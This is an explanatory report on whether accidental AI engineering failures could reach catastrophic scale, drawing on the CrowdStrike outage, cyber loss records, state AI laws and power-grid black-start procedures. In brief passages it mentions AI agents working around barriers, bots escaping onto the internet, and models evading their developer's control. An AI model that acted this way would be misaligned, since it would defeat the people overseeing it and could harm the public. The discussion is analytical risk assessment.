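# Whether an accidental AI engineering failure could reach catastrophic scale

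## What counts as an accident, an attack and a catastrophe

Software runs power grids, hospitals, ports, payment systems and telephone networks, and it fails often. Most failures are small, though a few have stopped airlines or banks for a day. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, search old code for flaws, and increasingly control physical equipment. An accidental AI engineering failure is a harmful, unintended malfunction that arises from this work. Some people expect nothing worse than a long and expensive outage, while others think an honest mistake could leave a country without power for weeks and cause many deaths.

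### The Gartner prediction

In a widely repeated prediction, the consultancy Gartner (2026) said in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The prediction concerns AI in "cyber-physical systems", which sense, compute and act on the physical world and range from industrial controllers to robots. Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, expects the cause to be something like "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Gartner's example is a power network that uses AI to continuously balance generation against consumption. A badly configured forecasting model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability, and the control system then cuts whole regions off from the grid or sheds load, deliberately disconnecting some customers to protect the rest.

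Gartner made the prediction in a press release and published no probability, loss estimate or method. It also didn't specify what would make the prediction come true. Closing one port for an afternoon might count, or it might take the shutdown of an entire national grid. Even a national shutdown is not necessarily a catastrophe. Almost all of Italy, a G20 member, lost power on 28 September 2003 after a line in Switzerland flashed over to a tree, and nearly everyone had electricity again by that night. If a misconfigured model caused a similar blackout in 2027, Gartner's prediction would be correct, but the event would not show how large such a loss can become.

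Most of the consultants quoted in Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) found that scenario plausible. Matt Morris of Ghostline Strategies said that if a pressure valve's normal readings creep upward over months, an AI system monitoring it may treat the change as background noise, where an experienced operator would suspect trouble. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that an AI system becomes part of the control system as soon as it influences a physical process, even indirectly, and that its owners should then apply the same safety engineering to it as to any other control.

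The critics in CybersecAsia objected that the method was missing and that vendors' marketing easily amplifies such claims. They also argued that an AI error rarely acts alone and that the damage comes from surrounding weaknesses, such as automated accounts with too many privileges, poorly separated networks and absent monitoring. Many of the people on both sides sell software or advice, so neither side is disinterested. The critics may well be right about causes. But if surrounding weaknesses let a wrong setting spread, that is a reason to divide the blame differently, not to expect a smaller loss.

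### Where AI enters

AI can contribute to an accident in at least four ways. First, programmers use it to write code, which can contain errors that go unnoticed for a long time. Second, security teams use it to look for flaws. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and each discovery puts operators under pressure to patch before an attacker exploits the flaw. Third, operators use AI to help run industrial equipment. IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) lists industrial optimisation, predictive control and automated safety decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2024 that infrastructure companies had used AI for many years to make predictions and spot anomalies,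 mainly in cyber defence and other business tasks. Fourth, AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and act directly on other computers.

### Accident and attack

An accident is a harmful failure that no human intended, whether it began in a design, code, a configuration or an AI system's own action. An attack is harm that a person or organisation set out to cause. If an engineer installs a faulty update that unintentionally crashes a hospital's systems, the crash is an accident, even though the engineer meant to install the update.

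Arnold and Toner (2021) drew much the same distinction in *AI Accidents*, an early policy paper for CSET. At the time, companies used AI mostly to rank newsfeeds, target advertisements and recognise speech, and the public worried mainly about deliberate misuse. Arnold and Toner argued that unintended disasters should be treated as just as urgent as AI moved into power plants and hospitals, and they sorted failures into three kinds. In a failure of robustness, an unusual input makes the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer meant. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

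Arnold and Toner illustrated these with invented stories, two of which describe blackouts at an imaginary utility. In one, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally releases simulated data into a public feed. The data show a huge oversupply of electricity, so the utility's software shuts down several large plants within seconds, and the region loses power. In the other, prices soar during a heat wave, and a newer version of the software runs the turbines up and down to increase profit until dozens of them break, because it was not programmed to account for wear and tear. Because the stories are invented, they are not evidence of how often such failures happen or what they cost. They do illustrate a difference that affects the size of a loss, since the plants in the first story are intact and can restart, while the turbines in the second need to be repaired or replaced.

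Four cases test the definitions.

*A wrong line of AI-written code* is an accident, just as it would be if a programmer had typed it by mistake, even if a human reviewer approved it. It would be an attack if somebody had tampered with the model to make it write flawed code. If an outsider later finds an innocent flaw and uses it to do damage, the damage is an attack even though the flaw was a mistake.

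A bad automatic control decision is an accident when it results from a broken sensor, stray test data or a badly chosen objective. It is an attack if someone fed in false data on purpose. Arnold and Toner mention researchers who got computer vision systems to ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. The machinery responds to a false reading in the same way whether a fault or an attacker produced it, so where a single bad input is enough to cause the damage, an accident can in principle do as much harm as an attack.

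Suppose an AI system discovers a flaw in software that hundreds of utilities run. The vendor, afraid that attackers will exploit it, writes a fix overnight and skips some of the tests, and the fix crashes the controllers. The outage is an accident because no attacker did anything. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021, which CybersecAsia cites, counts as an attack, even though the operators stopped the pipeline themselves as a precaution after criminals hit the company's office systems with ransomware. The criminals may not have wanted the pipeline to stop, but they set out to harm the company.

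Harm that an AI agent does without anyone asking for it is also an accident, because an attack needs a person or an organisation behind it. If a user ordered the harm, it is an attack with an AI system as the tool. The label "accident" fits less well here than in other cases because an agent, unlike a broken script, can try again after a failure or look for a way round a barrier. Some accidents may therefore unfold like attacks. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes researchers' alarm at bots that found their way onto the internet. Sorting by human intent is still practical, because investigators can often establish what people intended but have much less evidence about an AI system's goals.

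### Three levels of loss

"Catastrophe" needs a size as well as a cause. Three levels, each far above the one before, are enough to keep the argument straight.

| Level | Rough threshold | A known accident of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | $1 billion or 50 deaths | The CrowdStrike update, July 2024 |
| National catastrophe | $100 billion or thousands of deaths in one country | The Bhopal gas leak, India, December 1984 |
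| Global catastrophe | Millions of deaths or a comparable worldwide collapse | No known engineering accident |

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of several billion dollars. At Bhopal, toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. No known software failure has come near that level, and software had no part in the Bhopal disaster. Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, has long blamed a saboteur rather than an accident. The Covid-19 pandemic was large enough for the bottom row, but scientists still dispute whether it began with an accident.

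The thresholds in money and in lives are roughly consistent. Equating $1 billion with 50 deaths implies $20 million per death, and at that rate $100 billion corresponds to 5,000 deaths. One million deaths is 200 times as many. Evidence that a failure could reach one level is therefore very weak evidence that it could reach the next.

The figures for a serious incident come from American state law, which calls the risk of such a loss "catastrophic". California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property,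 in a single incident. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody could therefore qualify.

Size alone does not suffice, however. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
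- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Most honest engineering mistakes seem to fall outside this list. If an AI assistant writes a wrong line, an engineer approves it and 200 people die in the resulting blackout, the model has done none of these things. The list does cover an agent that escapes its user's control. California's legislators named malfunctions alongside malicious uses in the law's opening findings, but loss of control is the only example they gave that resembles a malfunction.

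Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a plain coding error, however much damage it causes, so those reports may contain little about accidental engineering failures.

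New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same thresholds and the same list of conduct. Neither law counts a fall in share value as damage to property, so a stock-market panic after an outage cannot turn a small accident into a legal catastrophe. As first signed, the RAISE Act covered "critical harms" to 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and a California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier SB 53 draft also gives 100. Both states later lowered the number to 50 and kept the billion-dollar threshold. Both figures are best treated as rough. Illinois followed in July 2026 with substantially the same core requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

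The definitions used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set no thresholds in dollars or numbers of dead. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event a serious AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, serious violations of rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. One death is far below the table's threshold of 50, but the word "irreversible" makes the infrastructure test much harder to meet. A blackout like Italy's, had AI caused it, would not meet that test because the power came back, though it might still qualify as a serious incident because of the deaths or damage it caused.

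The same paper defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Unlike a fixed sum, this definition takes account of how much a society can absorb. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual US output, while a loss of $10 billion could overwhelm a small country. Fixed sums are better for comparing events, so the table uses them. The OECD terms cover intentional misuse as well as malfunction, so a count of AI incidents based on them would mix accidents with attacks.

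### How often, how large, and how large at most

Much of the disagreement about accidental failures comes from confusing how often they happen, how large they usually are, and how large they could get. The last of these is the *ceiling*, the greatest loss that a given kind of failure could cause.

Two industries with the same average losses can have very different records. Suppose one suffers 100 software failures a year at $10 million each, and the other suffers one failure per century, on average, at $100 billion. Both lose an average of $1 billion a year. After thirty years, the first has had about 3,000 failures, enough to estimate its risk well. The second, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, has roughly a three-in-four chance of having had no failures at all (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). Thirty years without a failure is evidence against a much higher risk, since an industry with a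 10 per cent yearly chance of disaster would have only a 4 per cent chance of such a record. But it cannot rule out the rarer disaster, and it is weaker evidence still if the industry has since changed how it writes and runs its software.

Gartner's prediction is about frequency, since a single shutdown before a certain date would make it true. The critics in CybersecAsia argue about causes. Arnold and Toner thought AI might produce more accidents than the space shuttle or nuclear power because it would be so widely used, which is also a claim about frequency. None of them estimates how severe the worst failure could be. AI could well make failures rarer but the worst ones more severe. AI tools may catch most ordinary bugs before release, but if thousands of operators come to rely on the same few tools, an error those tools miss may reach all those operators at once.

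## The argument that software failures are bounded and recoverable

Sceptics do have an answer to the question of severity. They expect even the worst accidental software failure to be modest, because engineers can replace a broken program with a working copy far more easily than they can rebuild a flooded substation. No single writer sets out the whole argument, but it comes to four premises:

1. A software failure leaves machines and buildings intact.
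2. Undoing the faulty change ends the failure.
3. Meanwhile people, and systems that the fault did not reach, keep essential services going.
4. The outage is therefore short, and its cost is small beside that of a natural disaster.

If all of this is true, AI could cause many accidents without ever causing a national catastrophe, and it would make little difference whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code.

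### Reversibility and the loss record

Most of the numbers on the sceptical side come from Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent who also works in reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. His central idea is *reversibility*, or how easily people can undo damage. In *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (2023), he compared two attacks on energy suppliers. Colonial Pipeline was running again within five days of the ransomware attack in 2021. A missile struck the Syvash wind farm in Ukraine in 2022, and the farm was still out of service nine months later.

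Johansmeyer (2024) argued in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that reversibility seems to limit how much a cyber event can cost. Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers in 2021. Crews had to replace them, and 1.1 million people in Louisiana had no power for more than a week. When hackers cut off power to 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, the outage lasted six hours at most.

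*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events from 1998 to 2024 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. Johansmeyer started with sixteen events he already knew of, searched popular articles about expensive computer viruses for more, and gathered 93 loss estimates from 20 sources. He chose the estimate he found most credible for each event, and these add up to about $356 billion. His earlier count, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, came to $326.4 billion in 2024 prices.

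Johansmeyer (2025) points out in *Lights Out* that no single cyber event has cost more than $40 billion before inflation, and he uses that fact to dismiss much larger projections, including a blackout scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's. The most expensive event was MyDoom, a 2004 email worm, at $38 billion. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times his cyber total at the time. In 2024 alone they cost $318 billion, according to *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025). Cyber losses have also shrunk. About 82 per cent of the total came before 2005, and no event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion.

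Johansmeyer acknowledges that these loss estimates are rough. His only source for the Chernobyl virus of 1998 gives a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he settled on $1 billion. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, three of the four largest events, he used figures from Mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear. His combined figure for the four most recent events has ranged from about $5 billion to $10 billion between publications. Still, security firms and journalists have more reason to exaggerate losses than to play them down, so better data would probably help his case.

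The losses from the SoBig and MyDoom worms support this argument less well. In 2025 dollars, each cost about $73 billion, not very far below the $100 billion threshold for a national catastrophe. The losses were spread across many countries, and the estimates may well be inflated. But anyone who trusts the record enough to cite it should also accept that purely digital, fully reversible damage has come close to that threshold.

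Johansmeyer's selection of events matters more for accidents. He leaves out losses to a single victim, however large, so a company that wrecked its own systems with a bad update would not appear. Of his 24 events, 23 involve malicious software or break-ins, and the only accident is the CrowdStrike failure. His search started from lists of computer viruses, which helps explain the imbalance. It missed the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Overgrown trees and poor monitoring started it, but a software bug had silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realise they were losing lines. Johansmeyer puts the cost at under $10 billion. If it was near that sum, the blackout would rank among his ten largest events. His record is therefore useful evidence about what worms and ransomware have cost, but it provides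 little evidence about accidents.

### Lewis, and Narayanan and Kapoor

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that no catastrophic cyberattack had ever happened. He defines a catastrophe as an event with mass effects, including casualties and destruction, which is a stricter test than a sum of money. He attributes the absence of such attacks partly to most attackers lacking the skill to cause physical damage, and to the difficulty of organising attacks on many targets at once. The states that could do serious harm, chiefly Russia and China, fear retaliation and care more about espionage and coercion. He also argues that modern economies are tougher than they look. Before the Second World War, planners expected bombing to break civilian morale and industrial production, but resistance hardened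 and factories resumed work.

Most of these reasons don't apply to accidents. A bug has no motive and can't be deterred by threats of retaliation. The difficulty of reaching many targets at once largely disappears when a trusted supplier sends them all the same update. The resilience of economies does apply to accidents, though Lewis overstates it. He writes that no one died in the 2003 blackout, but the public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City. That toll is enough for a serious incident but far below the thousands of deaths in a national catastrophe, so his broader point still holds.

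Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, which had large effects on society, but over decades. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers there demand proof that a system works. Since nobody can predict which harms will come, they want governments to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer this to confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

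One can accept this case for building resilience without believing that enough resilience already exists. The forecast of slow adoption matters more to the sceptical argument. If hospitals and grid operators take up AI over decades, engineers will see plenty of small failures before they risk a large one. But programmers adopted AI very quickly, so a hospital that has never knowingly bought an AI system may already depend on code written by one.

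### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The CrowdStrike failure, the only accident on Johansmeyer's list, is the best available test of the four premises. CrowdStrike's investigators did not name AI as a cause, but the failure began with the kind of small mistake that either a human or an AI programmer could make.

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to detect signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early whenever the computer starts. A crash in the kernel brings down the whole machine, while a crash in an ordinary program stops only that program.

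The company sent out two kinds of update. It released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small configuration files, called Rapid Response Content, that the sensor used to recognize new attack techniques. Because these files were meant to arrive quickly, the company did not stage their release, and customers had no comparable way to delay them. A customer who deliberately ran an older version of the sensor could still receive the latest file within minutes.

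CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company added a feature whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In the tests and the first live files, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On 19 July a new file put a specific criterion in that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows. An automatic validator had approved the file because its rules also assumed 21 inputs.

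CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline during that period were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines. The 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The effects were widespread because many large organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

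Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that were already crashing every time they started. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to reboot, preferably on a wired connection, so that the computer might download the corrected file before it crashed again. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the bad file. If the disk was encrypted, they might need a recovery key first.

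CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. It reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, and that the number online normally varies by around 1 per cent from week to week. Those figures include sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still down on 24 July was probably well above 3 per cent.

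The American Hospital Association (2024) reported on the day of the outage that some hospitals noticed little or nothing, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Some were affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down. Staff switched to downtime procedures, their routines for working without computers. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes a later study in JAMA Network Open that found disrupted digital services at 759 or more American hospitals. More than a fifth of the observed outages involved services that patients use directly. The study measured whether hospital systems responded over the internet, not harm to patients.

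Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta took much longer. It cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and disrupted travel for more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500 flights, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Delta's chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The airline estimated $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in other costs, according to a regulatory filing that Fortune (2024) reported.

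Estimates of the total differ by a factor of three. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the 500 largest American companies except Microsoft, with the largest losses in healthcare ($1.9 billion) and banking ($1.1 billion). Johansmeyer prefers an estimate of $1.7 billion from Cyence, another analytics firm, mainly because it fits better with what insurers expected to pay. He treats the two figures as competing estimates of the same loss, but Parametrix left out every smaller company and every foreign one, so if its figure is right, the worldwide loss was more than $5.4 billion. The lower estimate also seems hard to reconcile with Delta's filing, because Delta alone would account for almost a third of it. Still, even a loss of $10 billion would be only a tenth the size of a national catastrophe.

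### How the premises hold up

No computer needed replacing after the CrowdStrike failure, as the sceptics would predict. Office computers, servers and check-in desks generally survive bad software, but a wrong command can break a turbine or a transformer. Whether equipment stays intact therefore depends on which equipment the software controls.

The CrowdStrike outage fits much less well with the idea that undoing the change ends the failure. CrowdStrike undid its change in 78 minutes, but full recovery took about ten days, partly because of the labour involved. If a technician spent fifteen minutes on each of the 8.5 million computers, the job would take more than two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Many machines needed less attention than that, and thousands of organisations worked in parallel. Still, the outage required millions of separate repairs,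 far more than the number of poles and transformers that Ida brought down. This counts against Johansmeyer's explanation that cyber events cost little partly because repairs are concentrated in fewer places than after a storm. The outage stayed short because each repair was so easy.

Delta's trouble had another source, a backlog of schedule changes. Its crew-tracking program was running again by about 11 a.m. on the first day, according to Cliffipedia's *2024 Delta Air Lines disruption*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, but by then so many changes were waiting that the program could not catch up. Pilots and flight attendants were in the wrong cities, so Delta could not assemble full crews, and the resulting cancellations created more changes to process. The disruption lasted for several days even though the software was working.

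Software engineers call a purer form of this problem *metastable failure*, in which a computer system stays down after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes the pattern with an example along these lines. A database can answer 300 queries a second, and an application sends it 280. A network fault lasting a few seconds makes queries time out, so the application automatically sends each failed query again. The database now receives 560 queries a second, half of them repeats. It cannot answer that many in time, so most of them fail and the application repeats those too, which keeps the service down even after the network has recovered.

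Rolling back the latest change does not help in such a case, because the overload now sustains itself. Operators have to turn users away until the queue clears and then readmit them gradually, which usually works within hours. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) attributed at least four of fifteen major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to this mechanism. The outages it studied at various companies lasted from under two hours to about three days. Metastability is a good reason to distrust any recovery plan that relies only on reversing the latest change. On this evidence, though, it prolongs outages from hours to days and doesn't by itself turn a serious incident into a national catastrophe. A power grid that has shut down completely is harder to restore, because most power stations need outside electricity to start.

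Some changes also can't be undone. If a faulty script deletes both records and their backups, withdrawing the script will not restore them. CrowdStrike's faulty file only crashed computers, and deleting the file fixed them. A mistake in an equally privileged program could have erased their disks, which would have been much harder to repair.

Human improvisation and unaffected systems did keep most essential services going, as the sceptics expect. Hospitals treated patients, and three-quarters of the Fortune 500 escaped the failure. But over 99 per cent of Windows machines were unaffected because of the size of CrowdStrike's customer base, not because anyone had planned it. A similar mistake by a supplier with more customers would have left fewer working systems. Improvisation also has limits, since a hospital can divert ambulances only if a neighbouring hospital is open, and its staff can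 work from paper only if enough of them still know how. Where AI takes over routine work, fewer people will practise doing it by hand, so their ability to improvise may weaken even if the software becomes more reliable.

The remaining claim is that losses are small compared with those of a natural disaster. This is true of the CrowdStrike failure, which by either published estimate cost less than a tenth of Hurricane Ida's $65 billion. But natural disasters set a very loose upper limit. Hurricane Ian cost around $100 billion, and the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami cost roughly as much as all of Johansmeyer's cyber events combined. A software accident could cost much less than that earthquake and still be a national catastrophe. Natural disasters also cost 14 times as much in total, but a comparison of totals doesn't limit how much the worst single event could cost.

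In one respect, the aftermath supports Narayanan and Kapoor. CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, pausing at each step, and it lets customers control when they receive files. If these rules had been in force in July 2024, the bad file would probably have crashed only a small number of computers. But staging works best against faults that appear immediately. The new sensor that contained the miscount had gone through a staged release in February, and the miscount went unnoticed because nothing had yet triggered it.

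### What a record with no catastrophe can show

Sceptics can fairly reply that these are refinements, and that no software accident has caused a national catastrophe in decades of widespread computing. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how frequent an event could be despite such a record. If an event has not happened in n years, its yearly rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than about 3/n.

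The rule comes from the same calculation used to show that an industry averaging one disaster a century has a three-in-four chance of going thirty years without one. If the yearly chance of a disaster is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent, or about e^(−3), when pn = 3, so if the yearly chance were above 3/n, n years without a disaster would be less than 5 per cent likely.

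Johansmeyer's list covers the 27 years from 1998 to 2024. He was not looking for accidents, but one on the scale of a national catastrophe would hardly have escaped notice, so a count of zero seems safe. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/27, or about 11 per cent a year. That is good evidence against a software catastrophe every five years, but lowering the limit to 1 per cent a year would take 300 years without one.

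Counting countries separately gives a more reassuring limit for a single government but makes no difference to the world as a whole. Nineteen countries over 27 years make 513 country-years, which lowers the limit to about 0.6 per cent a year for each country, provided that their risks are similar and independent. With nineteen countries exposed, the limit on the chance that at least one of them suffers a catastrophe in a given year is still about 11 per cent.

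The limit is only an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. This arithmetic shouldn't change the mind of someone who has sound engineering reasons to think such an accident impossible. But their argument has to rest on those reasons, because the years without an accident are not enough to prove it.

The rule also assumes a constant yearly chance, which AI may have changed. If only the last three years resemble the future, the rule is too crude to use, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63 per cent a year, which is almost uninformative. Sceptics can object that the older years should still count, because testing, backups and rollbacks work much as they did before. They probably should, but nobody knows how much weight to give them.

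Four earlier CrowdStrike updates of the same type had worked without trouble, even though the miscount was already in the code. The company listed those successes among its reasons for releasing the fifth.

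## Restarting a power grid after total collapse

Fixing the software error that blacked out a grid does not restart it, because most large power stations need outside electricity to run the pumps, fans and control systems that get the main generator going. Engineers have to begin with the few generators that can start unaided and rebuild the network around them, a process called a *black start*. How long this takes matters a great deal for the sceptical argument. If a software error blacks out a country for a day, that is a serious incident, but a blackout of several weeks could be a national catastrophe even if no equipment were damaged.

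### How a grid collapses

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Any mismatch changes the frequency. The generators in conventional power stations all turn in step, at a speed that produces 50 cycles of alternating current a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes out of the spinning machines, and they slow down. The initial rate of fall is

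fall in Hz per second = f × P / (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, P the missing power, S the capacity of the generators running, and H the number of seconds for which their stored rotational energy could supply full output.

Suppose a European grid has 30,000 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity running and an inertia constant, H, of 4 seconds, and a 1,000 MW station fails. The frequency starts to fall by about 0.2 Hz a second, which gives other stations a few seconds to raise their output. If they can't, automatic relays begin to disconnect blocks of customers at around 49 Hz. Below about 47.5 Hz the generators start to disconnect themselves, because running at the wrong speed can damage their turbines. Each generator that disconnects worsens the shortage, and the grid can go dark within seconds.

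A collapse can also begin when one line disconnects. Its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect in turn. Uncontrolled voltage can cause a collapse too, as it did in Spain in 2025.

In all these cases, protective devices disconnect equipment before it is damaged. This spreads the collapse but also preserves the machines, so a country can lose all its power with its grid equipment intact. However, errors that defeat the protection can wreck transformers that take months or years to replace.

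### Black start, step by step

*Grid Insights Black Start* (2025), a guide from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes the first steps. Operators open circuit breakers across the dead network so that the first generator doesn't have to supply an entire city. They then start a black-start unit, often with the help of a small diesel generator. Hydroelectric stations are good black-start units because they need very little power to open their gates. The black-start unit powers the start of a nearby plant, called the next-start unit, and operators use the two together to energise transmission lines, reconnect a few customers and start more plants.

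The route from the first unit to a larger plant is called a cranking path. Energising it is difficult because a long high-voltage line with no customers on it behaves like a capacitor and raises the voltage, sometimes enough to make equipment disconnect. The generator has to counteract this rise, or operators have to connect coils or a little demand to hold the voltage down.

Large plants run badly at very low output, so operators next connect customers to the new network, adding them in small blocks. American planners commonly limit each block to about 5 per cent of the generating capacity already running, or 15 MW when 300 MW is running. By the formula above, adding a 15 MW block makes the frequency of such a small network fall by about 0.3 Hz a second until the generators respond, while the same block would have no noticeable effect on the 30,000 MW grid.

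Nobody knows exactly how much power a block will draw when it is reconnected. Normally refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners switch on and off at different times. If 10,000 refrigerators each run a third of the time, about 3,300 run at once. After several hours without power, all of them are warm, so all 10,000 start together and run until they are cold again. Engineers call this surge *cold load pickup*. If it raises the 15 MW block's demand to 45 MW, the frequency falls by almost 1 Hz a second, and operators have about a second before relays start cutting customers off again.

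A small powered network of this kind is called an island. The black-start unit usually runs in *isochronous* mode, adjusting its output to keep the frequency constant, while other generators share the load. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) was written by staff of the US energy regulator and the bodies that oversee grid reliability. One transmission company told them that there was no verified list of generators able to run in isochronous mode, and that some plants it had dealt with were unfamiliar with the mode. A month or two before the study came out, Texas began requiring owners to declare whether their plants could run in this mode.

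Rooftop solar panels make an island harder to control because they may switch themselves back on when power returns to a street. If too many do so at once, a fragile island gets more generation than it can use.

Finally, operators join the islands. Before they close the breaker between two of them, the frequencies and voltages must match, and the two alternating currents must be at the same point in their cycle. A badly timed connection sends a large surge through both sides and can black them out again.

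If any step fails, that part of the grid usually goes dark and its operators start again with less fuel and battery charge. Large steam plants cool down while they wait, so they take longer to restart, and nuclear reactors may need a day or more. During the April 2025 blackout, the first attempts at both of Portugal's black-start plants failed. One plant succeeded 3 hours and 38 minutes after the blackout and the other after almost five hours, according to a timeline published soon afterwards by ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators.

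### Four collapses and their restarts

| Collapse | Trigger | People without power | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern United States and Ontario, August 2003 | Lines sagged into trees while a utility's alarms were down | About 50 million | 29 hours in New York City, up to four days in some places |
| Chile, February 2025 | Work on protection equipment disconnected a main line | About 98% of the population | 9 hours for 90% of regulated demand, 24 hours at most for the rest |
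| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage rose out of control | 50 to 60 million | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
| Cuba, March 2026 | Fuel ran short | About 10 million | About 29 hours |

Software's role was clearest in the first of these blackouts. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. Two processes had tried to change the same data at the same moment, a fault called a race condition, and the program went into an endless loop. The operators didn't notice, because a screen with no alarms looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. The server running the program failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.

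Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The final cascade began just after 16:05 and lasted about seven minutes. A US–Canadian task force later concluded that the utility could have stopped it by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. The bug was one cause of the blackout, because it took away the hour or more in which people could have prevented it. General Electric, which made the program, said its customers had run it for more than three million hours before the fault appeared. The restart was easier than a complete black start because part of western New York still had hydroelectric power from Niagara and the St Lawrence.

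Chile's blackout began with routine maintenance. Someone manually tried to resynchronise a communications module in the protection system of a 500-kilovolt line, according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a talk by Velar (2025), a manager at the national grid coordinator. This unexpectedly disconnected both of the line's circuits, which were carrying 1,800 MW south. The grid split in two 1.6 seconds later. The centre and south, with 70 per cent of the demand, collapsed in about four seconds, and the north collapsed after roughly four minutes. The coordinator found that nobody had obtained a work permit or told the national dispatch centre about the job, according to AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025).

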